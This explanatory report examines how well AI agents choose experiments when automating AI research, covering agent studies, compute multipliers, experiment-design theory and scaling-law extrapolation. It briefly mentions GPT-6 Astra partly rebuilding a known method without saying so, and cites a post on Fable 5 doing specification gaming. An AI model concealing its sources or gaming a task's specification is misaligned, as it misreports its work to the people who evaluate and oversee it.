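Owen and Bye also tried newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also started to build it, but stopped after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when given the paper's text. Fable 5.1's attempt is the most informative about experiment skill, because its own experiments led it to drop the right idea.

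### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a question. The questions came from two unpublished papers. One was whether small changes to a language model's parameters can control its personality traits separately, and the other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Researchers who had worked on those papers reviewed the agents' answers as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The study calls this method a shadow evaluation.

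The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension. Each had $3,000 for language model use, plus separate credits for GPUs. The reviewers gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the tabular data paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Beforehand, twelve of the study's coauthors had estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%.

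The agents did the engineering well. They debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and caught false results from their own subagents. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses poorly, mostly using small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropping an idea after a negative result. The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

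Small tests are a good way to save compute if they rarely reject good ideas. Suppose that one of six ideas is good, and that a small test would detect it 30% of the time and a test five times as large would detect it 90% of the time. If compute is short, it may make sense to run the small tests and move on to other ideas. These agents had plenty of budget left and didn't move on to better ideas, so saving compute with small tests didn't help them.

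The order of experiments also mattered. The personality agent repeated its main finding on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters before it ran a fair comparison with a rival method, and that comparison overturned the finding. If it had run the comparison first, it would not have needed most of the larger runs.

The agents had access to AI reviewers, and their own review subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. These reviews raised many of the problems the human experts later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither agent started over. It's unclear how good the AI reviewer's judgment was, since it may reject everything.

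Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. It covered only two research questions in five runs, two of which were pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The main runs used one scaffold, OpenClaw, and a bug in it forced 19 restarts. The agent lost some of its working memory each time. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them toward writing up negative results. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. A rerun of the tabular data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and another scaffold, Codex, had many of the same failures, so OpenClaw is probably not their main cause.

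### Unspent budgets and compute as the limit

The personality agent used just over a third of its $3,000 and the other agent about 40%, although both could check their spending and had instructions to use what was left. More money would not have helped a researcher who left some unspent. But this money paid for the agents' thinking and coding, while experiment compute had its own budget, so the unspent money is only indirect evidence about experiment compute. Kirgis and colleagues report that neither agent fully used its computational resources, and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not the small number of them.

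GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, spent its $3,000 budget too quickly. Its scaffold restarted it whenever it stopped early, and the money ran out in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the budget trying different hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate only when little remained, which partly explains why its experiments were too small. A scaffold can easily make an agent spend its budget, but it is harder to get the agent to save enough for the decisive experiments, and that pacing is part of experiment skill.

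In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They had three agents write 117 computer science papers, none of which was good enough for a leading venue. To see whether better hardware would help, they reran eight topics three times each with the Codex agent, using H100s instead of the slower A6000 chips. The average score from AI reviewers fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10, and the researchers concluded that compute is not the bottleneck.

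This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. If the scores of individual papers have a standard deviation of about 0.85, as Codex's papers did under a different AI reviewer, the difference between the average scores of the two sets of 24 papers has a standard error of about 0.25. Chance could easily have produced the drop or hidden a small improvement. The paper also gives the hardware as one H100 in one place and eight in another. Codex planned only about six experiments per paper, and faster chips don't help much if an agent doesn't plan more experiments. Some of the paper's other results suggest that compute may matter a little. Zhang and colleagues judged that 56% of papers on GPU-heavy topics had too few experiments, against 40% on topics that needed only ordinary processors, although they attribute this to the broader scope of GPU research.

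In *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (2026), Girit, Shor and colleagues gave agents a much simpler task, learning an AI judge's hidden preferences from a limited number of scores. These agents also left some of their scoring budget unused by default. Fable 5 did best with small budgets but gained nothing from the largest one, where it did about as well as the older Opus 4.6. Its advantage in skill disappeared as the budget grew, whereas the best models' multipliers in TasteVal stayed roughly constant between 10 and 40 hours. A multiplier from small experiments may therefore not apply to large ones.

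All of this suggests that judgment currently limits these agents more than compute does. But if they learned to choose better experiments, they might soon run short of compute.

### Judging and proposing ideas

A lab with fixed compute also has to decide which ideas to test. Two participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw this as the real difficulty, because AI systems can easily produce many ideas but may not be able to tell which are good.

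On TASTE, the test of AI safety proposals, the best model agreed with researchers 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it may do no better than chance. Researchers scored clearly higher, at an estimated 77%, but Baig and colleagues built the test from cases where people are likely to agree. They had researchers discuss the proposals in pairs, kept only confident judgments, and required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Before the discussions, agreement was only 53%. Much of the disagreement was about how well a technique would work, a question that experiments can help answer.

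Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks but scored near chance, so general ability doesn't seem to be enough. Almost none of the models scored clearly above chance, and with only 92 pairs, small differences between them don't mean much.

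IdeaTaste tests the research ideas that models propose themselves. Agents read the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which Zhong, Xu and colleagues compared with human papers published in 2026. They looked for matches in contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and gave more weight to matches that are rare among human papers. By this measure, human papers match one another only 11 to 14% of the time, and the agents reached about 18% of that level. Proposal sets up to 17 times as large didn't close the gap.

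A proposal that nobody pursued could still be good, since researchers follow fashions. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the human papers most in expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. This is a serious weakness for a lab with little compute, because failed proposals still use up experiments. The six models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the best models might do better.

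Ratings made before ideas are tested can also overstate the advantage of model-generated ideas. *rTaste* (2026) describes a study by Si and colleagues in which that advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

Some of this judgment may be trainable. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports that a model trained on citation counts learned to judge which papers would have more impact, even in later years and unfamiliar fields. A second model, trained with the first one's judgments as its reward, proposed ideas rated above those of strong general models. Citations are an imperfect guide for a lab with limited chips, though, because they don't account for how much compute a result took.

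### Narrow skill or too few tests

These results may mean that agents are skilled at running experiments, but only for some kinds of task. The clearest evidence is that the same model can do very well on one kind of task and poorly on another. According to the post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 set a new record for training a small image classifier, starting from a 1.98-second solution that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve. In InnovationEval, Fable 5 made no progress even with thousands of GPU-hours.

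The other reading is that the open-ended tests are too few, and the models in them too old, to settle the question. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 was slightly less efficient than the best experts even with a clear score. The shadow evaluations therefore can't show whether an advantage over experts survives in open-ended research, because the agent had none to begin with. Neither those evaluations nor the InnovationEval runs described here included Opus 5.5, which has the multiplier of 2.3. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been very fast and that recent models do far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have.

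Newer models weaken this second reading somewhat. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored above the best experts on TasteVal, but they fell short of SDPO even though they had probably read about it. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a similar shortfall on a larger set of tasks. Five models fell below the target on 25 research challenges in which agents had 12 hours, H100s and the freedom to develop their own experiments and metrics. But on TasteVal's tasks with hidden scoring, the newer of two models seemed to cope better.

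The narrow reading fits the evidence better for inventing methods and judging proposals, where models that do well on TasteVal still fall short. The evidence on the efficiency of open-ended research is much thinner, because none of these studies gave people and agents the same question and the same compute. The agents did badly by the standard of finished papers, but the human researchers had much more time and far more GPU hours for the two unpublished papers.

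### How much progress depends on clear metrics

If most AI progress comes from improving results on known metrics, agents' weak judgment in open-ended research may not matter much. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up work with clear metrics, such as making AI systems more efficient, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress. They argue that speeding up part of the work even a hundredfold has little effect if the slowest part stays the same.

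People who expect faster progress can point to agents that have beaten experts at training small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones, both of which have clear scores. A lab could also shift its effort to whatever agents do well, according to Davidson's strongest-link argument. AI companies don't concede that their agents are limited to tasks with clear scores. As Kirgis and colleagues note, Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions as evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, although another AI model judged those sessions.

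The overall multiplier depends on how much of a lab's experiment compute goes to work with clear metrics. Suppose the share is 80%, and agents have a multiplier of 2.3 on that work but no advantage elsewhere. The lab then needs 0.8 ÷ 2.3 + 0.2 = 0.55 of its former compute to get the same results, an overall multiplier of 1.8. The table gives other cases.

| Share of compute on clear metrics | Multiplier of 2.3 there | Multiplier of 10 there | Unlimited multiplier there |
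|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 6.9 | 20 |

At today's multiplier, the share of research that is open-ended makes only a modest difference. It becomes decisive if agents get much better at work with clear metrics and stay poor at the rest. These limits assume that a lab needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, so they would be looser if the lab could replace some open-ended research with more optimization.

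Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. The public record doesn't settle it either. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found in August that discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply, but discovery of optimizations, which usually have clear metrics, had not accelerated dramatically. That count covers only public discoveries, and AI companies have good reason to keep improvements to their training methods secret.

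## How much better experiment choice can save in theory

The best model on TasteVal needed less than half the experts' compute, but that doesn't show how much more an ideal experimenter could save. Statisticians have worked out the limit for simple, well-defined problems. In some of them, good design greatly reduces the number of experiments needed, but all of them require some minimum number regardless of design.

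### What an experiment is worth

Suppose a lab is considering a new method for its next large training run. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the method would save 100,000 H100 hours and a 70% chance that it would waste 50,000. Using it untested would lose 5,000 hours on average (0.3 × 100,000 − 0.7 × 50,000), so the lab leaves it out. If the lab knew for certain whether the method worked, it would use it only if it would save compute, and would gain 30,000 hours on average.

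This gain is the expected value of perfect information. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes it as the most anyone should pay for any investigation of the question. In an MIT lecture, Richard de Neufville recommends calculating it first to rule out tests that cost too much. In this example, no experiment is worth more than 30,000 H100 hours, however well the lab designs it.

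Real experiments are worth less. A test that gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth 17,000 hours to this lab. If the lab had started with only a 5% chance that the method works, the same test would be worth nothing, because even a positive result would raise the chance to only 17% and the lab would still leave the method out. The University of Illinois' *ECE 307* course notes give the general rule that information has no value if it leads to the same decision in every case.

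In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure for experiments that aim at knowledge and not at a particular decision. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible answer. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and 64 equally likely answers have 6 bits. An experiment's expected information gain is the entropy before the experiment minus the average entropy after it. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes the same quantity as the expected improvement in a forecaster's score, where the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer.

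In the lab's example, the entropy is 0.88 bits before the test. A negative result lowers it to 0.46, but a positive result raises it to 0.95, because the chance that the method works becomes 63%, which is closer to even than before. The average entropy after the test, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.65, so the expected gain is about 0.24 bits. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) points out that the expected gain is never negative, although a single result can leave a researcher less certain.

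With the 5% starting belief, the test has an expected information gain of 0.06 bits but no value for the decision. An agent that chose experiments only by information gain could therefore use up its compute on questions that don't affect what the lab does.

### Finding one change among 64

Suppose a lab makes 64 changes to its training code, and one of them makes the model worse. Each test shows whether the problem appears with a chosen set of the changes switched on. Testing the changes one at a time takes about 32 tests on average. Switching on half of them instead shows which half contains the harmful change. Repeating this with the remaining changes finds it in 6 tests, a compute multiplier of about 5.4.

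Testing a single change first gains only 0.12 bits of information on average, because the answer will almost certainly be no. Testing half the changes at once gains a full bit, the most any yes-or-no test can provide. The minimum number of tests that always finds the culprit is therefore log₂ 64 = 6. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) shows that the chance of success falls exponentially as the number of tests drops below this minimum. Four tests have only 16 possible sets of results, so they can identify the culprit at most 25% of the time.

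Each bit of prior knowledge lowers the minimum number of tests by one. If the training logs rule out 48 of the 64 changes, they provide 2 bits, and 4 tests are enough. Unreliable tests raise the minimum. *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011) gives a formula for this increase. If a lab's tests give the wrong answer 10% of the time, it needs about 11 tests to be nearly sure which change is the culprit.

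The method also assumes that a group test is positive if and only if the group contains a culprit, as *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (2014) states. This assumption fails when changes interact. Suppose a new learning rate and a new normalization layer are each harmless alone but make training unstable together. A random split puts them in different halves about half the time, and then neither half shows the problem. The 64 changes form 2,016 possible pairs, so the minimum rises to 11 tests, and the lab has to design them to detect pairs. If any combination of the changes could be responsible, the minimum is 64 tests. One change can also hide another's effect, so a negative result doesn't always mean that every change in the group is harmless.

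Programmers have long used repeated halving to find bugs, so research agents would gain little by rediscovering it. They could gain more by recognizing which changes are likely to interact and testing those together.

### The cost of seed noise

Many experiments have to measure a small difference instead of answering yes or no. If σ is the standard deviation of the seed noise and Δ is the true difference between two methods, the number of runs each method needs is

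2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ Δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ ÷ Δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference equal to the seed noise therefore takes about 16 runs of each method.

Pairing lowers this number. The lab trains the old and new methods with the same random starting values and data order, then subtracts one result from the other. If chance tends to shift both results in the same direction, the subtraction removes much of its effect. With a correlation of ρ between the results, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.8, that gives 3.1, or 4 pairs after rounding up.

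| True difference | Runs per method, unpaired | Pairs, with correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the seed noise | 4 | 1 |
| Equal to it | 16 | 4 |
| Half of it | 63 | 13 |
| A tenth of it | 1,570 | 314 |

These figures assume the lab already knows the size of the noise. If it has to estimate the noise from the same few runs, it needs about 6 pairs instead of 4.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the effect of pairing seeds in a simulated economy where an AI system learned tax policies with and without a basic income. Results from the same seed had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. With 44 runs, the paired comparison clearly showed that the basic income reduced wealth inequality, while an unpaired analysis could not rule out zero effect. The unpaired interval was 4.6 times as wide, so an unpaired analysis would have needed about 21 times as many runs to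 be as precise.

Language-model training may not behave the same way. A change to the model's structure can make the same seed produce quite different starting values, and pairing saves nothing if the results are uncorrelated. Sharma also notes that a negative correlation makes pairing worse than separate runs.

Labs can also reduce noise by averaging scores over several checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from one training run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that this improved predictions of large models' performance from small ones. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that a lab can tune a method's settings once, instead of again for every repeat, and get nearly the same reliability with 1/51 of the compute if it varies everything else, such as the data split and the starting values.

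None of this removes the squared ratio. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) proves that the ratio appears in the minimum number of runs for any method that reliably finds the better of two options with normally distributed noise. Giving more runs to the noisier option saves at most half the total. The squared ratio matters as a field matures and the remaining improvements get smaller. Pairing at a correlation of 0.8 cuts the runs needed by a factor of five, but improvements that are 2.2 times smaller take about five times as many runs, which cancels the saving.

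Skipping the repeats is risky. Bouthillier and colleagues found that run-to-run variation was about as large as the typical published improvement on their tasks. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm and found a statistically significant difference between them. It recommends measuring the noise with at least 20 pilot runs, because small pilots tend to underestimate it. An unlucky pilot of five runs could lead a researcher to plan 7 runs when 17 are needed. At frontier scale, 20 pilot runs take too much compute, so a lab has to guess the noise from smaller models.

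### Many options and few rounds

A lab that compares many options can save more by dropping the weak ones early. Kaufmann and colleagues also have a minimum for this problem:

total runs ≥ 2 × ln(1 ÷ 2.4δ) × Σ (σ ÷ Δᵢ)²

Here δ is the accepted chance of choosing wrongly, and Δᵢ is the gap between option i and the best option. For the best option, Δᵢ is its lead over the runner-up. Each option adds its own term, so an ideal experimenter spends most runs on options nearly as good as the best and very few on those that are much worse.

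This requires feedback, because a lab that plans every run in advance doesn't know which options are close and has to give all of them as many runs as the closest pair needs. Suppose there are 64 options. The runner-up trails the best by 1 standard deviation of seed noise, two options trail by 1.4, four by 2, eight by 2.8 and the other 48 by 4. By the rule of 16 × (σ ÷ Δ)², separating these groups from the best takes 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 runs per option, respectively. The table shows the total number of runs for different numbers of rounds.

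| Rounds | When the lab drops weak options | Total runs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 1,024 | none |
| 2 | After 2 runs each | 240 | 4.3 times |
| 3 | After 1 and 4 runs each | 160 | 6.4 times |
| 5 | After 1, 2, 4 and 8 runs each | 128 | 8 times |

The second round brings most of the saving. The example is optimistic because it assumes the lab drops options at the right moments and ignores the extra runs needed to avoid mistakes across 63 comparisons. For a 5% chance of error, the minimum from Kaufmann and colleagues is 34 runs, so even an ideal method could reduce the number of runs in the five-round plan by at most a factor of about four.

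Running experiments in rounds also takes longer. With enough chips, a lab could finish all 1,024 runs in the time one run takes, while the five-round plan takes at least five times as long. A company with many chips and a deadline may reasonably run them all at once, even though this wastes compute.

For some problems, the lab can choose every test in advance without waiting for results. To find one culprit among 64 changes, it can give each change a six-digit binary number and run six tests at once, each switching on the changes with a 1 in a different position. If there are several culprits and the lab wants to identify them with certainty, planning every test in advance takes more tests. For d culprits among n changes, *Group Testing on General Set-Systems* (2022) gives a minimum on the order of d² log n ÷ log d tests in a single round, compared with d log(n ÷ d) when each test can depend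 on earlier results. If the lab accepts a small chance of error, *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* reports that testing randomly chosen groups can work about as well as choosing each test based on earlier results.

### Stopping weak runs early

Successive halving is a simple method for deciding which runs to end early. It starts many runs with different settings, trains each for a short time, drops the worst ones and gives the rest more training.

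Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, give an example in which full training takes 81 passes through the data and each round keeps the best third:

1. Train 81 settings for 1 pass each.
2. Train the best 27 up to 3 passes.
3. Train the best 9 up to 9 passes.
4. Train the best 3 up to 27 passes.
5. Train the best one for the full 81 passes.

Each round takes at most 81 passes, so the total is at most 405. Training all 81 settings to the end would take 6,561 passes, about 16 times as many.

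The saving depends on early results predicting final ones. Suppose two settings would finish with losses of 3.00 and 3.02. Li and colleagues show that the lab can be sure which is better only once each loss is within 0.01 of its final value, half the final difference. If a setting that would eventually finish best improves slowly at first and ranks 30th after one pass, successive halving drops it in the first round. Small models can also give misleading rankings.

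A lab usually doesn't know in advance how early it can judge a run, so Hyperband tries several schedules, from starting many runs and judging them quickly to starting a few and waiting longer. With a maximum of 81 passes, it uses the schedule above and then four others, which start with 27 settings for 3 passes each, 9 settings for 9 passes, 6 for 27 and 5 for all 81. The last schedule stops no runs early, so it is ordinary random search.

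If early results turn out to be useless, Hyperband's last schedule still works because it is plain random search. It uses about a quarter of the total compute, so Hyperband would take roughly four times as long as random search alone. *DEHB* (2021) states the general guarantee that Hyperband is slower than random search by at most a constant factor.

On three image datasets, Hyperband found good settings more than 20 times as fast as random search. On a wider range of tasks, it was 5 to 30 times as fast as several popular forms of Bayesian optimization, which use earlier results to predict which settings to try next. But on a dataset of house numbers, a Bayesian method that also stopped weak runs early did better than Hyperband, which suggests that predicting good settings and stopping bad runs can work well together.

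These figures come from small image models and from comparisons with methods that mostly trained every setting to the end. Research labs already watch their runs and cancel hopeless ones, so switching to Hyperband wouldn't make them 20 times as efficient.

Hyperband also has a version of the rounds problem. A lab can finish sooner by keeping only the best ninth of settings each time, which cuts the five rounds above to three but discards 72 of the 81 settings after a single pass. Li and colleagues found that this choice didn't affect results much, and they recommend keeping a third or a quarter.

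### Language models as experiment designers

Calculating expected information gain requires a probability for each hypothesis and a prediction of what each experiment would show if that hypothesis were true. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) describes this explicit model of the world as what separates the Bayesian approach from rules of thumb. Nobody has such a model for most AI research. Language models might help by supplying the probabilities from what they have read.

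*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested this on simulated choices among biology experiments. A language model called Ibis0 output its beliefs, and a separate calculation used them to select the experiment with the highest expected information gain. This method gained more information per experiment than the alternatives, including random choice and frontier models. Its advantage was largest on two of the datasets, while on a third the best frontier models did about as well. The test measured information gained about a given question, so it doesn't show whether the model would find the questions that matter.

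*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) reports that without such help, language models are often poor at choosing informative questions in sequence. The researchers trained models on the game Twenty Questions, with information gain as the reward. The trained models asked better questions, including about new categories of objects, and some of the improvement carried over to medical dialogues. So part of experiment design looks like a general skill that models can learn in a setting that takes little compute. But training runs have little in common with Twenty Questions or medical dialogues, since a result can take days and seed noise can reverse it.

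Some of the best models on TasteVal also made little use of repeated seeds or early stopping. The calculations above suggest that repeated seeds matter most where differences are small, and early stopping where many runs are clearly failing.

### Better designs and better beliefs

For any fixed set of beliefs, there is a best possible experiment plan, which limits how much a smarter agent can save by choosing experiments better. A simple program can achieve much of that saving with repeated halving, pairing and early stopping, which are all published methods. A lab that already uses these methods well would gain much less from a smarter agent than the factors of 5 to 20 in these examples.

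Better beliefs can lower the minimum average number of tests. *Adaptive Group Testing on Networks with Community Structure* (2021) gives the general rule that the average number of yes-or-no tests can't be smaller than the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs. Suppose an engineer correctly puts a 90% probability on one of the 64 changes. The entropy falls from 6 bits to about 1.1. If the engineer tests that change first and, when it isn't the one, repeatedly halves the rest, the average is 1.6 tests instead of 6.

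Knowing roughly how large an effect will be also helps. Kaufmann and colleagues compare a test of fixed length with one that can stop after any pair of runs. If the experimenter knows the size of the difference but not which option is better, the flexible test needs about a quarter as many runs when the accepted error rate is very low. That advantage disappears if the size is unknown. For larger sets of options, *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) shows that only one way of dividing runs among them can reach the theoretical minimum. That division depends on the options' true averages, which the experimenter doesn't know at the start.

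Beliefs only save compute if they are accurate. If the change the engineer considers 90% likely to be the cause is really no more likely than the others, testing it first adds about one test. Ruling out the true cause is worse, because an engineer who narrows the 64 changes to the wrong 16 will run four tests and blame a harmless change, unless a fifth test checks it. An overconfident agent could therefore run fewer experiments and still make less progress.

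This limits where very large compute multipliers could come from. An agent that needed a tenth as many tests as a lab using repeated halving would average 0.6 tests per problem, so in at least 40% of cases it would have to identify the culprit without running any tests.

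## When small runs predict large ones

A lab can also save compute by making each experiment smaller, as long as the result still holds for the large model it plans to build. The simplest approach is to compare two methods at one small size and keep the better one. That fails if the ranking reverses as models grow, so researchers often train models of several sizes and extrapolate the trend.

### Extrapolating from a ladder of runs

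A model's loss usually falls along a smooth curve as its training compute increases. A scaling law is a formula that describes such a curve, often

L = E + a ÷ C^α

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The rest, a ÷ C^α, is the excess loss. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, excess loss forms a straight line with a slope of −α. A lab can therefore train a series of small models of increasing size, fit a line to their results, and extend it to the larger size whose loss it wants to predict.

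Suppose method A has an excess loss of 1.00 × C^−0.10 and method B has one of 1.20 × C^−0.13, where C is compute measured in multiples of the smallest run's compute.

| Compute | Excess loss, A | Excess loss, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.200 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 1.040 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.890 |
| 30 | 0.712 | 0.771 |
| 440 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.362 |

A single comparison at any size from 1 to 30 units favors A, but B's excess loss is 20% higher than A's at 1 unit and only 8% higher at 30. B overtakes A at 1.2^(1/0.03), or about 440 units. The four runs from 1 to 30 take 44 units per method, so estimating both slopes takes 88 units, while training both methods at 10,000 units would take 20,000.

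B's compute multiplier relative to A also depends on scale. To match B's loss at compute C, A needs about 0.16 × C^1.3 units of compute, so the multiplier is 0.16 × C^0.3. It is 0.16 at 1 unit and 2.6 at 10,000 units, and it doubles with every tenfold increase.

Noise can make the extrapolation inaccurate. If each run's excess loss has a random error of 1%, the ladder measures the true slope difference of 0.030 with a standard error of about 0.0055. An error of that size moves the estimated crossover to about 220 or 1,200 units, depending on its direction. The table shows how often the lab would still choose correctly for a target of 10,000.

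| Random error per run | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 2% | 87% |
| 3% | 77% |
| 5% | 67% |

With an error of 2%, running the whole ladder three times raises the chance to 97% and takes only 264 units. But if the two true slopes are equal, extrapolating makes the decision worse, because the predicted difference at 10,000 units is about three times as noisy as a direct comparison of the two 30-unit runs.

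Seed noise of 0.003, as in the speedrun example, would be only about 0.4% of an excess loss of 0.8. Poorly chosen settings can cause much larger errors, and repeating the runs doesn't remove them.

### How Kaplan's rule went wrong

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used small runs to work out how to split a growing compute budget between model size and training data. They found the best model size grows as C^0.88, where C is compute, or as C^0.73 after correcting for batch size (the amount of data per update). In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind got an exponent of 0.5. With 100 times the compute, the best model would be 29 times as large and train on 3.5 times as much data if the exponent is 0.73, but ten times as large and train on ten times as much data if it is 0.5.

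Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. DeepMind followed its own rule to train Chinchilla, which did better than larger models with a similar compute budget.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected one choice after another to find out what had gone wrong. These are the exponents for one of its two datasets.

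| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

Kaplan's team left out the compute of a model's last layer, which is a small share of the total for a large model but most of it for a very small one. The team also gave every model the same warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises. For small models, this period was longer than the best training run. The team used the same large batch for every size too, so the small models got only a few hundred updates.

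Hoffmann's team had suspected the learning-rate decay, but Porian and colleagues found that it made little difference. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 to how Kaplan's team counted parameters in small models. Their explanation and Porian's both include the last layer, but Pearce and Song start from Kaplan's corrected exponent and didn't identify the warmup problem.

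Porian and colleagues got the right answer with roughly Kaplan's compute budget, so more compute wasn't necessary. Their final experiment, including tuning, took about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.06% of the Chinchilla run, and its predicted model size was within 15% of Chinchilla's. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 scale.

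However, Porian and colleagues knew which answer they were trying to explain. A researcher in 2020 would have had little warning of the error, because the wrong rule fits the data as well as the right one. In the reproduction of the wrong rule, the fitted line explains 99.9% of the variation in the best model size, compared with 99.7% after all the corrections.

### Small models need more tuning

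In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that poor tuning is the main reason small models seem unreliable. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

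Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including a good one at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. A lab that makes four tries at every size will usually miss the good settings for its small models, so their losses will be higher than they could be and the scaling curve will look too steep.

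A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one chip, so 256 tries take less than 256 chip hours. Lourie and colleagues used this approach to study where to put the normalization layers that keep a network's internal values in a stable range. Their small models pointed to the arrangement that the field had taken years to settle on, though this is a weaker test than predicting an unknown answer. Lourie and colleagues also warn that small errors compound when a lab extrapolates the loss itself, so small runs are better for learning which method scales well than for forecasting an exact result.

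### Choosing training data

In the most thorough test of whether small runs lead to the right decision, *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether results from the small models correctly predicted which one gave better benchmark scores at 1 billion parameters.

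Ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models, which take about 2% of the compute, got roughly 80% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. None of eight ways to extrapolate from several sizes did better for the same compute. This may be because, as the noise calculation above suggests, measuring the datasets' slopes adds more error than information if most of them improve at similar rates. Magnusson and colleagues did often see the trends cross, but couldn't easily tell real crossings from noise.

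The choice of measure made a large difference. A benchmark usually counts how many answers are right, so a small model gets no credit for raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.1% to 1%. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by that probability, they could predict more than 80% of the decisions on five benchmarks with 0.01% of the target's compute. Two of these were coding tests on which small models' ordinary scores had been almost useless for prediction. Scoring by probability didn't help on two math benchmarks.

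Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by a general rule, whereas a company would tune it for the dataset it chose. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, 2025) found that even a slight change in a small model's learning rate can reverse which of two datasets looks better. Tuning the learning rate for every small run would solve this but require many more runs, so the team instead trained the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual.

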